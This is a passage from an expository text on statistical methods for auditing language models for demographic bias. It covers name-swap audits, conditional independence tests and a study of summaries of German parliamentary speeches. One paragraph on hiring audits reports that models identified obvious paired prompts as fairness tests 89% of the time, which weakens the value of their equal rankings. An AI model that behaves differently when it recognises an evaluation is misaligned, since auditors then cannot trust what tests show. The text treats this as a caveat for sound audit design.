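| None (name, age and gender removed from both) | 11.9% | 1.00 |

Young and Matthews present the last row as a way to reduce bias. It also shows how often the model changes its answer when the input stays the same, because the two versions of a case should be identical without the name, age and gender. On this reading, the 12.0% in the first row is not evidence of bias, even though it is far above the 5% that the audit allowed for random variation.

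When both name and gender were changed, the female version was rated less urgent in about 8.2% of pairs and the male version in about 3.8%. This imbalance is good evidence that gender affected the ratings, because random changes should go in both directions equally often. The same-gender swap and the identical prompts showed no such imbalance. For chest pain, 91 changes disadvantaged the woman and 10 disadvantaged the man.

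The results for Gemini-3-Flash are harder to interpret. Changing only the name or only the gender altered 18% to 19% of its ratings, while changing both altered 11.7%. The prompts with a single change went through a different service from the main audit, which may explain the difference. All the prompts in a comparison should go through the same service.

Stated identities need a different control, because no synonym for "Black" changes only the wording. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted the word "standing" as a placebo. In a selection task with five models, adding "White" raised the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 0.025 and adding "Black" raised it by 0.102, while adding "standing" lowered it by 0.008. Adding an extra word therefore does not explain the effect of "Black", although a single placebo word shows little about how much the effect of an extra word varies.

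### What else a name signals

Even a within-group control does not show which feature of the names a model responds to. Names go in and out of fashion, so changing "Doris" to "Liam" changes the apparent age as well as the sex. Abdullah X points out that a name can also combine ancestry or class with broader cultural cues. If the Black names in an audit are more common among poorer families than the White names, a preference for the White names could be a response to class. The auditor can match names on typical birth year and social background, or include names that vary in both within each group.

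A single name can also distort the results. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, an audit of pain treatment, Young and Matthews (2026) used two names for each combination of race and sex. Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher than that of White men. The difference averaged 0.133 points on a 10-point scale when the White man was named Greg Baker, but only 0.010 when he was named Todd Walsh. If the audit had used only Greg Baker, its results would have suggested a small bias against White men.

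The measured bias can also depend on the type of cue. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. They signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement, and measured how each cue changed the answers compared with no cue. The changes for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, while the changes for users of the same race had a correlation of about 0.66 across different types of cue. Part of this difference comes from shared wording; for instance, all the name prompts contain the phrase "User name is". When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, it appeared to favour Black users with some cues and White users with others.

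Stating a person's group in the prompt is the clearest cue, but models may respond to it differently than to a name that suggests the group. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) measured net bias as how often a model's decisions shifted in a person's favour minus how often they shifted against them. For most models, net bias was smaller with names than with explicit labels. The models may have reacted to the labels themselves, or the names may have signalled the group less clearly. An audit should use the cues that appear in the application, and its conclusions apply only to those cues.

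### ChatGPT and its users' names

ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later conversations. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an early large audit by OpenAI, replayed the first messages of real conversations with different stored names. The study covered six models, two genders, four racial groups and 66 common tasks. A language model compared the responses and judged whether their differences reinforced a harmful stereotype.

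To remove the effect of random variation, they subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes. Suppose ChatGPT recommends nursing 30% of the time and medicine 70% of the time, whatever the name. In 21% of pairs, it advises Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor, which looks like a stereotype. In another 21%, it gives the reverse advice, so the net rate is zero.

The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% over random English prompts and was highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when writing stories, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The quality of responses did not differ significantly. Reinforcement learning after the initial training reduced the bias by a factor of roughly 3 to 12. People's judgments agreed closely with the language model's for gender, but less closely for race.

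The study also shows why testing one prompt is not enough. When asked for 5 projects for "ECE", ChatGPT took the abbreviation to mean either education or engineering, and the user's name affected how often it chose each. The difference disappeared when the request was for "some" projects instead of 5. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that replaying messages with new names misses any bias that depends on how different groups write or what they ask about.

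### Hiring decisions

For yes-or-no decisions, one answer per prompt can be enough if there are many prompts, because random changes in the answers favour each group equally often and cancel out in the average. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this design with 14 models. For each of 6,006 real job postings, they created four pairs of otherwise identical applicants, one with a distinctively Black name and the other with a distinctively White name. Each model decided whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview.

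Only pairs with different decisions provide evidence of a gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, invited only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points over all 24,024 pairs. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186.

Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of these results were no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. None significantly favoured White names. The largest gap was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. The gap for GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, was 0.14 points and not significant. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, but only one of their models dates from before 2024. Their confidence intervals account for repeated use of the same posting but not of the same name, so they probably understate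 the uncertainty about Black and White names in general.

Vohra and Ravikiran audited newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and found no significant differences after correction. They sent 40,726 requests, using five full names for each combination of race and sex. The rate of positive decisions was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for White applicants, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher. When models ranked four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect on ranking. An auditor therefore has to balance the order of the candidates as well as their names.

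In their audit, the models also ranked candidates equally every time when shown side-by-side applications that were identical except for the name or a hobby. When asked about the purpose of these requests, the models described them as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Equal rankings in such an obvious test are weak evidence of how a model treats applicants in practice, so Vohra and Ravikiran relied on rankings of candidates with different qualifications, in which every race appeared equally often at each level of quality.

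### Medical decisions and written summaries

For the main part of their November 2026 pain audit, Young and Matthews gave 50 cases written by clinicians to 14 models, some in more than one configuration. The prompts either stated the patient's identity or signalled it with one of ten first names per group. Across these cases and six simpler ones, none of the 1,386 comparisons with White men was significant after correction for all of them. A less strict correction within each configuration left six significant differences. All six occurred when the identity was stated, and they were towards higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients. The largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points out of 10.

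They also measured how often a model changed its answer when they repeated the same prompt. Changing the patient's identity typically raised this rate by only half a percentage point. The choice of model mattered far more. For the same White male patients, the share of responses recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models.

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) is the closest audit to the parliamentary example. It had four models write 982,656 summaries of synthetic résumés. It used eight names for each pairing of résumé and job posting, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Each summary had three factual sentences and one that assessed the applicant's fit for the job. The instructions required neutral references such as "they", and 99.6% of the summaries left out the first name, so the text rarely revealed the group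 directly.

The test for differences shuffled the group labels among the eight summaries of the same résumé and posting. For every model, the average length differed significantly between groups, but by at most 0.71 tokens (words or punctuation marks) in summaries of about 100 tokens. The positivity of the language differed by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The factual content was largely stable. The assessments varied more with the name, but mostly in a few extreme cases, and they did not consistently favour any group.

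Even the significant differences in length may not reflect race or sex. The audit used only 320 first names, so each appears in about 3,000 summaries, and shuffling labels separately for each résumé ignores this repetition. Nghiem and colleagues also found that the wording of summaries varied slightly more when the name changed than when the same prompt was repeated. But they had set the models to choose the most probable word at each step, which makes repeated summaries nearly identical, so almost any change to the prompt would have produced more variation than repeating it. Comparing summaries for two names from the same group would show how much of the extra variation is due to the group.

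## Adjusting for recorded characteristics

An auditor who chooses the cue can give both groups the same texts. An auditor with an archive of old summaries can't, because the speakers chose their own topics, and has to adjust for the differences afterwards. Suppose Z is a short list of recorded characteristics, such as a speech's topic, its length and the speaker's party. The null hypothesis is X ⫫ A | Z, with A = 1 for women and 0 for men. (When Z is the whole speech, the auditor faces further problems, which the next section covers.)

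### Shuffling within groups

In the earlier example, 60 of 100 speeches by women and 30 of 100 by men were on health, and the rest were on defence. The conditional null hypothesis holds in this example, but an ordinary shuffle gives both sexes about 45% health speeches, with a standard deviation of 7 points for the difference between them. The real difference of 30 points is larger than the difference in almost every shuffle, so the test rejects.

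When Z takes only a few values, the auditor can shuffle labels only among speeches with the same value of Z. Here the auditor would shuffle the labels of the 90 health speeches among themselves, and do the same for the 110 defence speeches. Under the null hypothesis, sex and summary are independent within each topic, so the test is valid for any statistic, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows.

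This stops working as Z includes more variables. Twenty topics, six parties and 18 legislative periods make 2,160 combinations, so an audit of 2,000 speeches would have less than one speech per combination on average. A speech alone in its combination has nothing to swap with. The same problem occurs with a single variable whose values rarely repeat, such as length in words.

Auditors often group such values into bins, but Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018) point out in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* that independence given Z does not imply independence within a bin. For example, among speeches of 500 to 1,000 words, women's might average 650 words and men's 850. If longer speeches get longer summaries, the summaries in this bin depend on sex even though the model responds only to length. Collecting more speeches makes the problem worse,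 because the test becomes more likely to detect this dependence.

### An impossibility theorem

No test can solve this problem in general. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) proved the following for continuous Z. If a test φ satisfies

P(φ = 1) ≤ α for every P with X ⫫ A | Z,

then it also satisfies

P(φ = 1) ≤ α for every P without X ⫫ A | Z.

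So a test that is valid for every conditionally independent distribution detects dependence no more often than an auditor who rejects at random 5% of the time. The theorem applies at every sample size, even if all the variables are bounded, and it covers a two-valued A such as sex. It requires Z to be continuous, so it does not apply to shuffling within topics.

The proof hides one variable inside another. Suppose the summaries depend on sex given the speech's duration, and a test detects this. One speech lasted 612.4 seconds. Change the recorded duration to 612.40000001 if the speaker was a woman, leave it alone if the speaker was a man, and do the same for every speech. Now Z reveals the speaker's sex, so the summary cannot add any information about it, and the null hypothesis is true. But the data have hardly changed, so the test still rejects about as often as before. Its power against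 the original distribution has become a type I error under the new one. (The full proof adds noise to keep Z continuous and deals with tests that are sensitive to tiny changes.)

An auditor can reasonably rule out distributions in which durations encode sex in the eighth decimal place, since nobody expects this in real data. The theorem shows that the auditor must rule out some distributions. Conditional tests exclude different ones, usually by assuming that some regression on Z is accurate enough.

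### Multiplying residuals

Shah and Peters' own test, the generalised covariance measure, assumes only that the auditor can predict the averages of X and A from Z. For now, let X be a single number, such as the warmth of a summary. The auditor fits one regression f̂ that predicts X from Z and another, ĝ, that predicts A from Z. The second gives the probability that a speaker is a woman. For each speech, the auditor multiplies the two residuals:

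Rᵢ = [Xᵢ − f̂(Zᵢ)] × [Aᵢ − ĝ(Zᵢ)].

The test statistic is

T = √n × mean(R) / SD(R),

and the test rejects at the 5% level if |T| exceeds 1.96.

Suppose Z is the speech's length in minutes, and that women tend to give shorter speeches, which get warmer summaries:

| Length | A | Predicted A | Warmth | Predicted warmth | Product of residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
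| 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.7 × −0.1 = 0.07 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.5 × 0.1 = −0.05 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 × −0.2 = 0.06 |

The products average 0.043 and have a standard deviation of 0.042, so T = √6 × 0.043/0.042 ≈ 2.5. Women's summaries are warmer than the length of their speeches predicts, and men's are mostly colder. Six speeches are far too few for the normal approximation behind the 1.96 threshold, so this example only illustrates the calculation.

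Using two regressions makes the test less sensitive to errors in either. Suppose there are 10,000 speeches, the residuals have standard deviations of 0.2 for warmth and 0.5 for sex, and the predictions are typically off by 0.01 for warmth and 0.05 for the probability of a woman. The errors can then shift T by at most

√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.5,

which raises the type I error rate to 8% at worst. If the auditor adjusted only the warmth scores, and the probability of a woman varied with length by a standard deviation of 0.2, the shift could reach 2 and the error rate about 50%. Formally, the product of the two mean squared errors has to shrink faster than 1/n.

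Shah and Peters show that applying HSIC, or another test that detects every kind of dependence, to the residuals can fail even when the regressions are perfect. In the table, a residual of 0.3 or −0.7 for A occurs only for three-minute speeches. If the warmth of summaries varies more for short speeches, the two residuals are dependent, although warmth and sex are independent given length. The residuals are still uncorrelated, and the generalised covariance measure tests only for correlation.

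For an embedding, the auditor computes T for each coordinate and takes the largest absolute value. The auditor sets the threshold by simulating the maximum of normal variables that have the same correlations as the residual products. Shah and Peters prefer the maximum to a sum of squares because a sum would accumulate small regression errors across 1,024 coordinates.

The test misses any dependence that leaves the residuals uncorrelated on average. If women's summaries all score 0.5 for warmth and men's score 0 or 1 equally often, T is close to zero. T can also be close to zero if women's summaries score higher than men's on health and lower on defence. Adding transformed coordinates, such as squares, can help if the auditor chooses them in advance.

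### Learning where to look

The projected covariance measure chooses the transformation from the data. Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing*, test whether a variable's average, given Z, still depends on X. For a two-valued A, its average is the probability of a woman, so this is the same as testing conditional independence. The test has two stages:

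1. On one half of the speeches, predict A from X and Z together. Then regress these predictions on Z and subtract the result. What remains is a function of the embedding and Z that measures how much the embedding adds to the prediction. Divide it by the estimated variance of A, so that speeches whose speaker's sex is easier to predict count for more.
2. On the other half, treat this function's value as the X in the generalised covariance measure. Regress it and A on Z, multiply the residuals and compute T. Reject if T exceeds 1.645.

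The threshold is one-sided because the first stage has fixed the direction of the effect. In the example with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, a flexible learner would learn that distance from 0.5 predicts sex, and the second stage would confirm it. The procedure resembles the classifier tests described earlier, except that the embedding has to improve on predictions from Z alone rather than on guessing. All speeches by one person should again go into the same half.

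A more obvious test compares how well two models predict sex, one with the embedding and one without. Lundborg and colleagues show that estimating the two models' errors on separate parts of the data wastes statistical power. Such a test can detect dependence only if the embedding reduces the mean squared error by an amount of order 1/√n, where n is the number of speeches. In a linear model, their own test can detect a reduction of order 1/n. For 10,000 speeches, 1/√n is 0.01 and 1/n is 0.0001.

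Different random splits can lead to different conclusions, so Lundborg and colleagues recommend averaging T over many splits. They keep the threshold at 1.645, which makes the test conservative because an average varies less than a single T.

### Shuffling with the right odds

The conditional permutation test still works with any statistic, such as the MMD between embeddings, but it requires the distribution of A given Z. Suppose that women give 70% of three-minute speeches and 30% of nine-minute ones, and that the data contain one speech of each length, one by a woman and one by a man. The probability that the woman gave the short speech and the man the long one is proportional to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The probability of the reverse is proportional to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The test therefore assigns the woman's label to the short speech in 84% of shuffles, compared with 50% in an ordinary permutation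 test.

In general, the probability of a permutation π is

P(π) ∝ q(A_π(1) | Z₁) × … × q(A_π(n) | Zₙ),

where q(a | z) is the probability of label a given z. A computer can draw such permutations by repeatedly pairing up the speeches and deciding whether to swap each pair's labels with the odds just described. Berrett and colleagues prove that the p-value is exactly valid if q is correct. A simpler relative, the conditional randomisation test of Candès and colleagues, draws a new label for each speech from q, so the number of women varies between draws.

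When q is an estimate, the type I error rate is at most α plus the total variation distance between the estimated and true joint distributions of all n labels. This distance can grow with the number of speeches because errors in the estimated probabilities accumulate. With 2,000 speeches and a typical error of one percentage point, it could be as large as about 0.45, which is too large for the bound to be useful. To bring it below 0.05, the typical error would have to be about a tenth of a percentage point. The bound covers the worst case over all test statistics, and Berrett and colleagues expect common ones to be more robust.

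An auditor can improve the estimate by also using speeches that have no summaries. A parliament's archive may record the topic, length and speaker's sex for hundreds of thousands of speeches, even if the model has summarised only 2,000. If the estimated odds that the speaker is a woman are wrong by the same factor for every speech, the factor cancels from P(π), so the permutation test is still valid, but the randomisation test, which redraws the labels, is not. The auditor could therefore estimate the permutation test's weights from decades with fewer women members, provided that topic and length were related to sex in the same way.

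### CLEAR

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence*, introduced a test that avoids predicting anything from the embedding or about it. Their method, CLEAR, only has to estimate the probability of a woman given Z. It works as follows:

1. Split the speeches in half. On one half, fit a regression π̂ that predicts A from Z.
2. On the other half, compute the residuals rᵢ = Aᵢ − π̂(Zᵢ).
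3. Connect each summary in that half to its k nearest neighbours by the distance between embeddings. By default, k is the fourth root of the number of summaries, rounded up.
4. Multiply the residuals at the two ends of every connection, or edge, and compute

T = −Σ rᵢrⱼ / √(Σ rᵢ²rⱼ²),

where both sums run over the edges. Reject if |T| exceeds 1.96.

If X ⫫ A | Z, the products average zero. If similar summaries come from speakers of the same sex more often than Z predicts, neighbours' residuals tend to share a sign and T is negative. Suppose the six speeches in the table have edges between the first and third, third and fifth, second and fourth, and fourth and sixth. Each edge joins two speeches by women or two by men. The products are 0.15, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.15, so T = −1/√0.29 ≈ −1.86, just short of significance. An edge between two women's speeches contributes little to T if Z already made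 it likely that both speakers were women.

A second version of CLEAR swaps the two halves and adds the results, so every speech contributes to the test. In one simulation with 500 observations, this raised the power from 46% to 66%.

CLEAR needs only one accurate regression, but it has no second regression to offset errors in the first. If π̂ does not capture that women speak more often on health, it underestimates the probability that the speaker is a woman for every health speech. These errors have the same sign, so their products are positive, and because summaries of health speeches are near each other, these products can cause a false alarm.

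Liu and colleagues checked for this danger in simulations where the null hypothesis held. In one set, they kept the real embeddings and adjustment variables from two of their applications and simulated an outcome that depended only on Z. At the 5% level, CLEAR rejected the null hypothesis in 4.8% to 6.0% of trials, while some other tests rejected it in up to 81%. The other tests were one that compares predictions with and without X, and several versions of one that uses a regression on X and Z to look for patterns in the residuals. The comparison did not include the projected covariance measure.

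In eight fully synthetic settings, with 30 coordinates in X and 20 in Z, the two-way version of CLEAR rejected in 5.4% to 7.8% of trials and the projected covariance measure in 3.8% to 9.0%. Each rate comes from 500 trials and has a standard error of about one percentage point. But CLEAR's rates were all above 5% and averaged 6.3%, so it probably rejects slightly too often. Averaging the projected covariance measure over several splits cut its rate to 0.2% or less.

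CLEAR had much more power than the projected covariance measure to detect curved effects. When the outcome depended on the square of a combination of 25 coordinates, CLEAR detected the effect in 88% of trials with 500 observations, compared with 10% for the projected covariance measure.

None of its applications concerned protected groups. Liu and colleagues tested whether embeddings of responses helped to predict three kinds of feedback after adjustment for length and other characteristics. They combined 200 random splits by doubling the median p-value, a rule that stays valid although the splits overlap:

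| Feedback | Texts | CLEAR, two-way | Projected covariance measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's quality ratings of chatbot replies | 3,400 | p = 0.002 | p = 0.077 |
| Errors found by people in mathematical solutions | 1,000 | p = 0.068 | p = 0.291 |
| A language model's choice between two answers | 3,000 | p = 0.0008 | p = 0.209 |

Two of these outcomes are binary, like a sex label, so the method can be applied to such labels directly. How well it performs with group labels is still unknown. A dependence on sex may be much weaker than a dependence on quality, and nearest neighbours in an embedding mostly share a topic. Liu and colleagues also warn that CLEAR can miss effects whose direction depends on Z, because neighbours with different values of Z then contribute products of opposite sign.

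The theory behind these tests requires different levels of accuracy. Typical error here means the root mean squared error:

| Test | What the auditor estimates from Z | Accuracy required |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling within groups | Nothing | None, but Z must take few values |
| Generalised covariance measure | Averages of A and X | Product of typical errors well below n^(−1/2) |
| Projected covariance measure | Averages of A and the learned function | Product of typical errors well below n^(−1/2) |
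| Conditional permutation, for any statistic | Distribution of A | Typical error well below n^(−1/2) |
| CLEAR | Average of A | Typical error well below (nk)^(−1/4) |

For 1,000 speeches in the test half, n^(−1/2) is about 0.03 and (nk)^(−1/4) about 0.11. These are rates rather than cut-offs.

### Auditing a ranking

*Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* (Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues, 2026) presents CONDOR, which is designed for auditors who can see a finished ranking of people but can't query the system that produced it. X is each person's rank, and Z is their task-relevant attributes, such as qualifications.

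The method computes three tables of how similar people are to each other, one each for Z, A and rank. It uses a form of ridge regression to remove from the A and rank tables whatever Z predicts, then turns the remaining similarities into distances. The score is the distance correlation between these two tables and runs from 0 to 1. To get a p-value, CONDOR fits a model of A given Z, redraws everyone's protected attribute from it 1,000 times and recomputes the score each time. This is the conditional randomisation test. By default, however, CONDOR fits the model to the audited data, a case that Berrett and colleagues' error bound doesn't cover.

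Ferrara and colleagues compared CONDOR with three other tests, including the kernel conditional independence test (KCI). In synthetic data on 1,000 people, a parameter β set how much the ranking depended directly on the protected attributes. CONDOR gave high p-values when β was zero and low ones otherwise, while KCI rejected conditional independence in some cases where β was zero. They also built rankings from real data on criminal defendants (COMPAS) and on incomes (Adult), mixing a merit score with a score based on protected attributes. When they replaced the protected attribute with random noise, CONDOR correctly detected no dependence, but KCI and a test based on partial distance correlation rejected conditional independence.

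CONDOR's advantage over KCI must come from how it computes the p-value, because the two methods use nearly the same score. The formulas in the paper use squared distances, and centring a table of squared distances gives −2 times the centred table of similarities. With the same kernels, CONDOR's score is therefore KCI's statistic divided by a normalising factor. KCI takes its p-value from an approximate theoretical distribution, while CONDOR redraws the protected attribute. The results support this redrawing step, which an auditor could combine with many other statistics. They don't measure the type I error rate, because they are maps of p-values rather than rejection rates over many datasets.

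CONDOR also missed real effects. In the COMPAS rankings, CONDOR and the other methods all reported no influence when β was small. Ferrara and colleagues describe this as correct, but any β above zero means that the ranking used the protected attribute. In a last experiment, they ranked the people in each of five datasets by a recorded outcome, such as income. Most protected attributes showed no influence, but race in the Adult data did, even after adjustment for 12 other attributes. This is a finding about incomes, since no algorithm had produced that ranking.

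### Direct and indirect influence

Ferrara and colleagues combine the conditional test with a marginal one. If both null hypotheses are true, they conclude that the attribute had no influence. If only the marginal null is false, they conclude that the influence runs through Z, and if both are false, that at least some of it is direct. They say it is causally impossible for only the conditional null to be false.

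That case can occur if two influences cancel. In the earlier example of a model that labeled women's uncritical speeches as critical, the marginal hypothesis held but the conditional one did not. The proof relies on the assumption that every open causal path produces a dependence, which rules out cancellation. An auditor should therefore run the conditional test even when the marginal test shows no dependence.

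Calling a dependence "direct" also assumes that the system saw nothing except Z and the protected attributes. If a recruiter's system read whole CVs and the auditor recorded only degrees and years of experience, any other qualification that differs between the sexes will look like direct discrimination. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (Thams and Lundborg, 2026) gives a formula for the false correlation between residuals that such an omission creates. If the omitted information explains 20% of the remaining variance in the ranking and 5% of the remaining variance in sex, and does so in the same way for both, the correlation is √(0.2 × 0.05) = 0.1. With 2,000 people, this alone would give a T of about 4.5.

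### Choosing what to adjust for

Adjusting for more variables can hide discrimination, because Z can itself reflect it. Suppose 100 women and 100 men do equally good work, but managers rate 60 of the men and 40 of the women "excellent". A system that shortlists everyone with that rating picks 60 men and 40 women. Given the rating, the decision is independent of sex, so the system should pass every test in this section. The tests would be right that the system treats men and women with the same rating alike, but adjusting for the rating would hide the managers' discrimination. Ferrara gives the example of credit models that deny loans to creditworthy minority applicants because their training data reflect historical redlining, the refusal of credit to whole neighbourhoods. Adjusting for an applicant's neighbourhood could hide this discrimination.

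A biased Z can also make a fair model look biased. Suppose assessors score women's care needs one point too low, and a model summarises the full case notes accurately without regard to sex. Among people with a score of 5, the women's real need is 6 and the men's is 5, so the women's summaries describe more problems. A test that adjusts for the score would find that the summaries depend on sex, and the auditor might conclude that the model exaggerates women's needs.

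Adjusting for a variable that the model influences can hide unequal treatment. If a model writes shorter summaries of women's speeches, adjusting for summary length removes that effect from the audit. Adjusting for the length of the original speech avoids this problem, because the model could not change it. Liu and colleagues adjusted for response length because they wanted to know what else raters rewarded, but an auditor of unequal treatment would usually want to include differences in length.

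Finally, some variables predict the protected attribute so well that little variation in it is left to test. If Z includes the speaker's first name, the predicted probability that the speaker is a woman is close to 0 or 1 in almost every case, and the residuals of A are close to zero. A non-significant result then reflects the lack of comparable women and men. The auditor can check for this by plotting the predicted probabilities for each sex and seeing how much they overlap.

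Since reasonable people may disagree about what belongs in Z, the auditor can choose several lists of characteristics in advance and report a result for each, starting with no adjustment. In the example of the managers' ratings, the auditor would find dependence on sex without adjustment, but not after adjusting for the rating. A reader could then see that the ratings account for the disparity, and ask whether they are fair.

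## Adjusting for a whole source text

An auditor who adjusts only for a speech's topic and length leaves out most of what the speaker said. Adjusting for the full text avoids this, but almost every speech is unique, so the auditor can't shuffle labels among identical speeches. The auditor has to adjust for an embedding ψ(Z) instead, and any information about the speech that the embedding loses can cause a false alarm.

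### Information beyond the source

In September 2026, Simnacher and colleagues proposed X ⫫ A | Z, with Z as the whole source text, as a general criterion for bias in generated text. They adapted the idea from work by Gentzkow and colleagues, who measured how strongly speeches in the US Congress reveal the speaker's party.

The criterion is narrow. A language model computes a summary from the speech, its own weights W and random sampling noise U:

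X = g(Z, W, U).

The noise is independent of the speaker. If the training data behind W are also independent of the tested speeches and their speakers' sex, the summary can depend on A only through Z. The null hypothesis is then true whatever the model does with the speech, so a model that responds to cues such as "as a mother" still passes the test.

A model that omits content selectively can also pass the test. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), most of the five models tested covered speakers from left-of-centre parties more completely than other speakers when summarising debates. If a model did this purely because of what the speakers said, the null hypothesis would still hold.

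A violation needs information from outside the speech, and the most likely source is memorisation. Simnacher and colleagues illustrate this with a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts by averaging the values of the k most similar training cases. When they trained it on the same cases they later tested, the projected covariance measure detected dependence, more often for k = 2 than for k = 10, because with k = 2 each case's own value makes up half of its prediction. When they used separate training data, the rejection rate stayed near 5%.

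### Embedding the summary and embedding the speech

Embedding the summary keeps the test valid, because if the full summary is independent of sex given the speech, so is any function of the summary. Simnacher, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved this for tests on images such as brain scans in *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images*. The auditor has to learn the embedding on separate data, or without using A. A poor embedding may lose the dependence the auditor is looking for, but this only reduces the test's power.

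Embedding the speech is riskier, because the embedding can lose information that the summary keeps. Suppose 100 women and 100 men speak about the budget, and 60 of the women and 40 of the men mention childcare. Each summary mentions childcare exactly when the speech does, so it adds no information about the speaker's gender beyond what is in the speech. Suppose also that the speech embedding records only that the subject was the budget. A mention of childcare in the summary then raises the probability that the speaker is a woman from 50% to 60%, so the null hypothesis is false for the embeddings even though it is true for the texts. The generalised covariance measure would give T ≈ 2.9 with these 200 speeches and about 9 with 2,000.

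Simnacher and colleagues call an embedding sufficient if it satisfies at least one of two conditions:

X ⫫ Z | ψ(Z), or A ⫫ Z | ψ(Z),

where X now stands for the summary's embedding. Under the first condition, ψ(Z) keeps everything in the speech that helps to predict the summary. Under the second, it keeps everything that helps to predict the speaker's sex. An embedding could therefore drop the phrase "as a mother" if summaries never reflect it, or a passage on interest rates if women and men are equally likely to include one.

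Either condition carries the null hypothesis over from the texts to the embeddings. For the first, the argument is

P(X | A, ψ(Z)) = E[P(X | A, Z) | A, ψ(Z)] = E[P(X | Z) | A, ψ(Z)] = P(X | ψ(Z)).

The first step averages over all speeches with the same embedding, the second uses the null hypothesis, and the third uses sufficiency. The argument for the second condition is the same with X and A swapped. The first condition concerns only the summary's embedding, so a coarser summary embedding makes that condition easier to satisfy but may reduce the test's power.

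The projected covariance measure requires only that ψ(Z) predict the average of A as well as the full speech does. For a two-valued attribute such as sex, this is the same as the second condition. No learned embedding will satisfy it exactly, so the loss has to be small compared with 1/√n. A fixed loss shifts the test statistic in proportion to √n, so a larger archive makes a false alarm more likely.

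An auditor also cannot confirm sufficiency from the data. As Thams and Lundborg point out, sufficiency is a statement of conditional independence, so the impossibility theorem applies to it. A richer embedding can show that the first one missed something, but not that it was sufficient.

An embedding can also contain too much information. If the embedder has memorised the parliamentary record and ψ(Z) identifies the speaker, ψ(Z) already determines A, and the test cannot detect anything the summary adds.

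### A simulation on real speeches

To see how much a missing embedding matters, Simnacher and colleagues kept real speeches and their summaries but simulated the attribute from a 32-number embedding of the speech alone, so the null hypothesis was true. They then ran the test with and without that embedding in ψ(Z), on 50 simulated datasets per setting. If the true error rate were 5%, the observed rate would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

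In one set of simulations, the attribute came from the Qwen3 embedder. When the adjustment included that embedding, a two-valued attribute produced false alarms in at most 12% of datasets, even with 10,000 speeches. When the adjustment used three other general-purpose embedders instead, the false alarm rate rose from 6% with 1,000 speeches to 48% with 5,000 and 86% with 10,000. Adding a representation from a classifier trained to predict the attribute lowered the rate at 10,000 speeches to 38%.

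When the attribute came from the Jina embedder, leaving that embedder out made little difference, and the highest rate for categorical attributes was around 13%. The other embedders evidently retained most of what mattered in Jina's vectors but not in Qwen3's, a difference that couldn't be predicted from the models' names. An auditor can run the same simulation on any collection of texts before testing the real attribute. However, the simulation can't account for features of a speech that may be related to sex but that none of the available embedders retain.

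In the simulation, the test detected real dependence at least 90% of the time with 10,000 speeches when ψ(Z) included the Qwen3 embedding that generated the attribute. With 1,000 speeches and an attribute based on Jina, only the test that used the Jina embeddings alone detected dependence more than about 10% of the time.

### The German Parliament study

The archive contains 274,598 speeches by 4,030 people, from September 1949 to May 2022, with a median length of 382 words. Two models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen 3.6 27B, summarised the speeches in three or four sentences each, using a prompt to give a concise, objective account of the main arguments and political positions. Gemma always output the most probable next word, while Qwen sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

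For the test on sex, Simnacher and colleagues used 169,463 speeches from the tenth to twentieth legislative periods, 71% of them by men. They trained classifiers on 118,624 and tested the remaining 50,839. For the test on party, they used seven parliamentary groups, with 125,947 speeches for training and 53,978 for testing. (The test samples for Qwen are slightly smaller because a few summaries came out empty.)

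They represented the texts in two ways. The "general" embedding joins the vectors of four pretrained embedders, 1,120 numbers in all. The "learned" embedding has 768 numbers and comes from a German language model with 134 million parameters, trained to predict the speaker's sex or party. One version learned from the speeches and another from the summaries. The table gives the test statistics, which are significant at the 5% level above 1.645:

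| Speech embedding | Summary embedding | Sex, Gemma | Sex, Qwen | Party, Gemma | Party, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | General | 24.7 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 51.3 |
| General and learned | General and learned | 4.2 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 18.3 |
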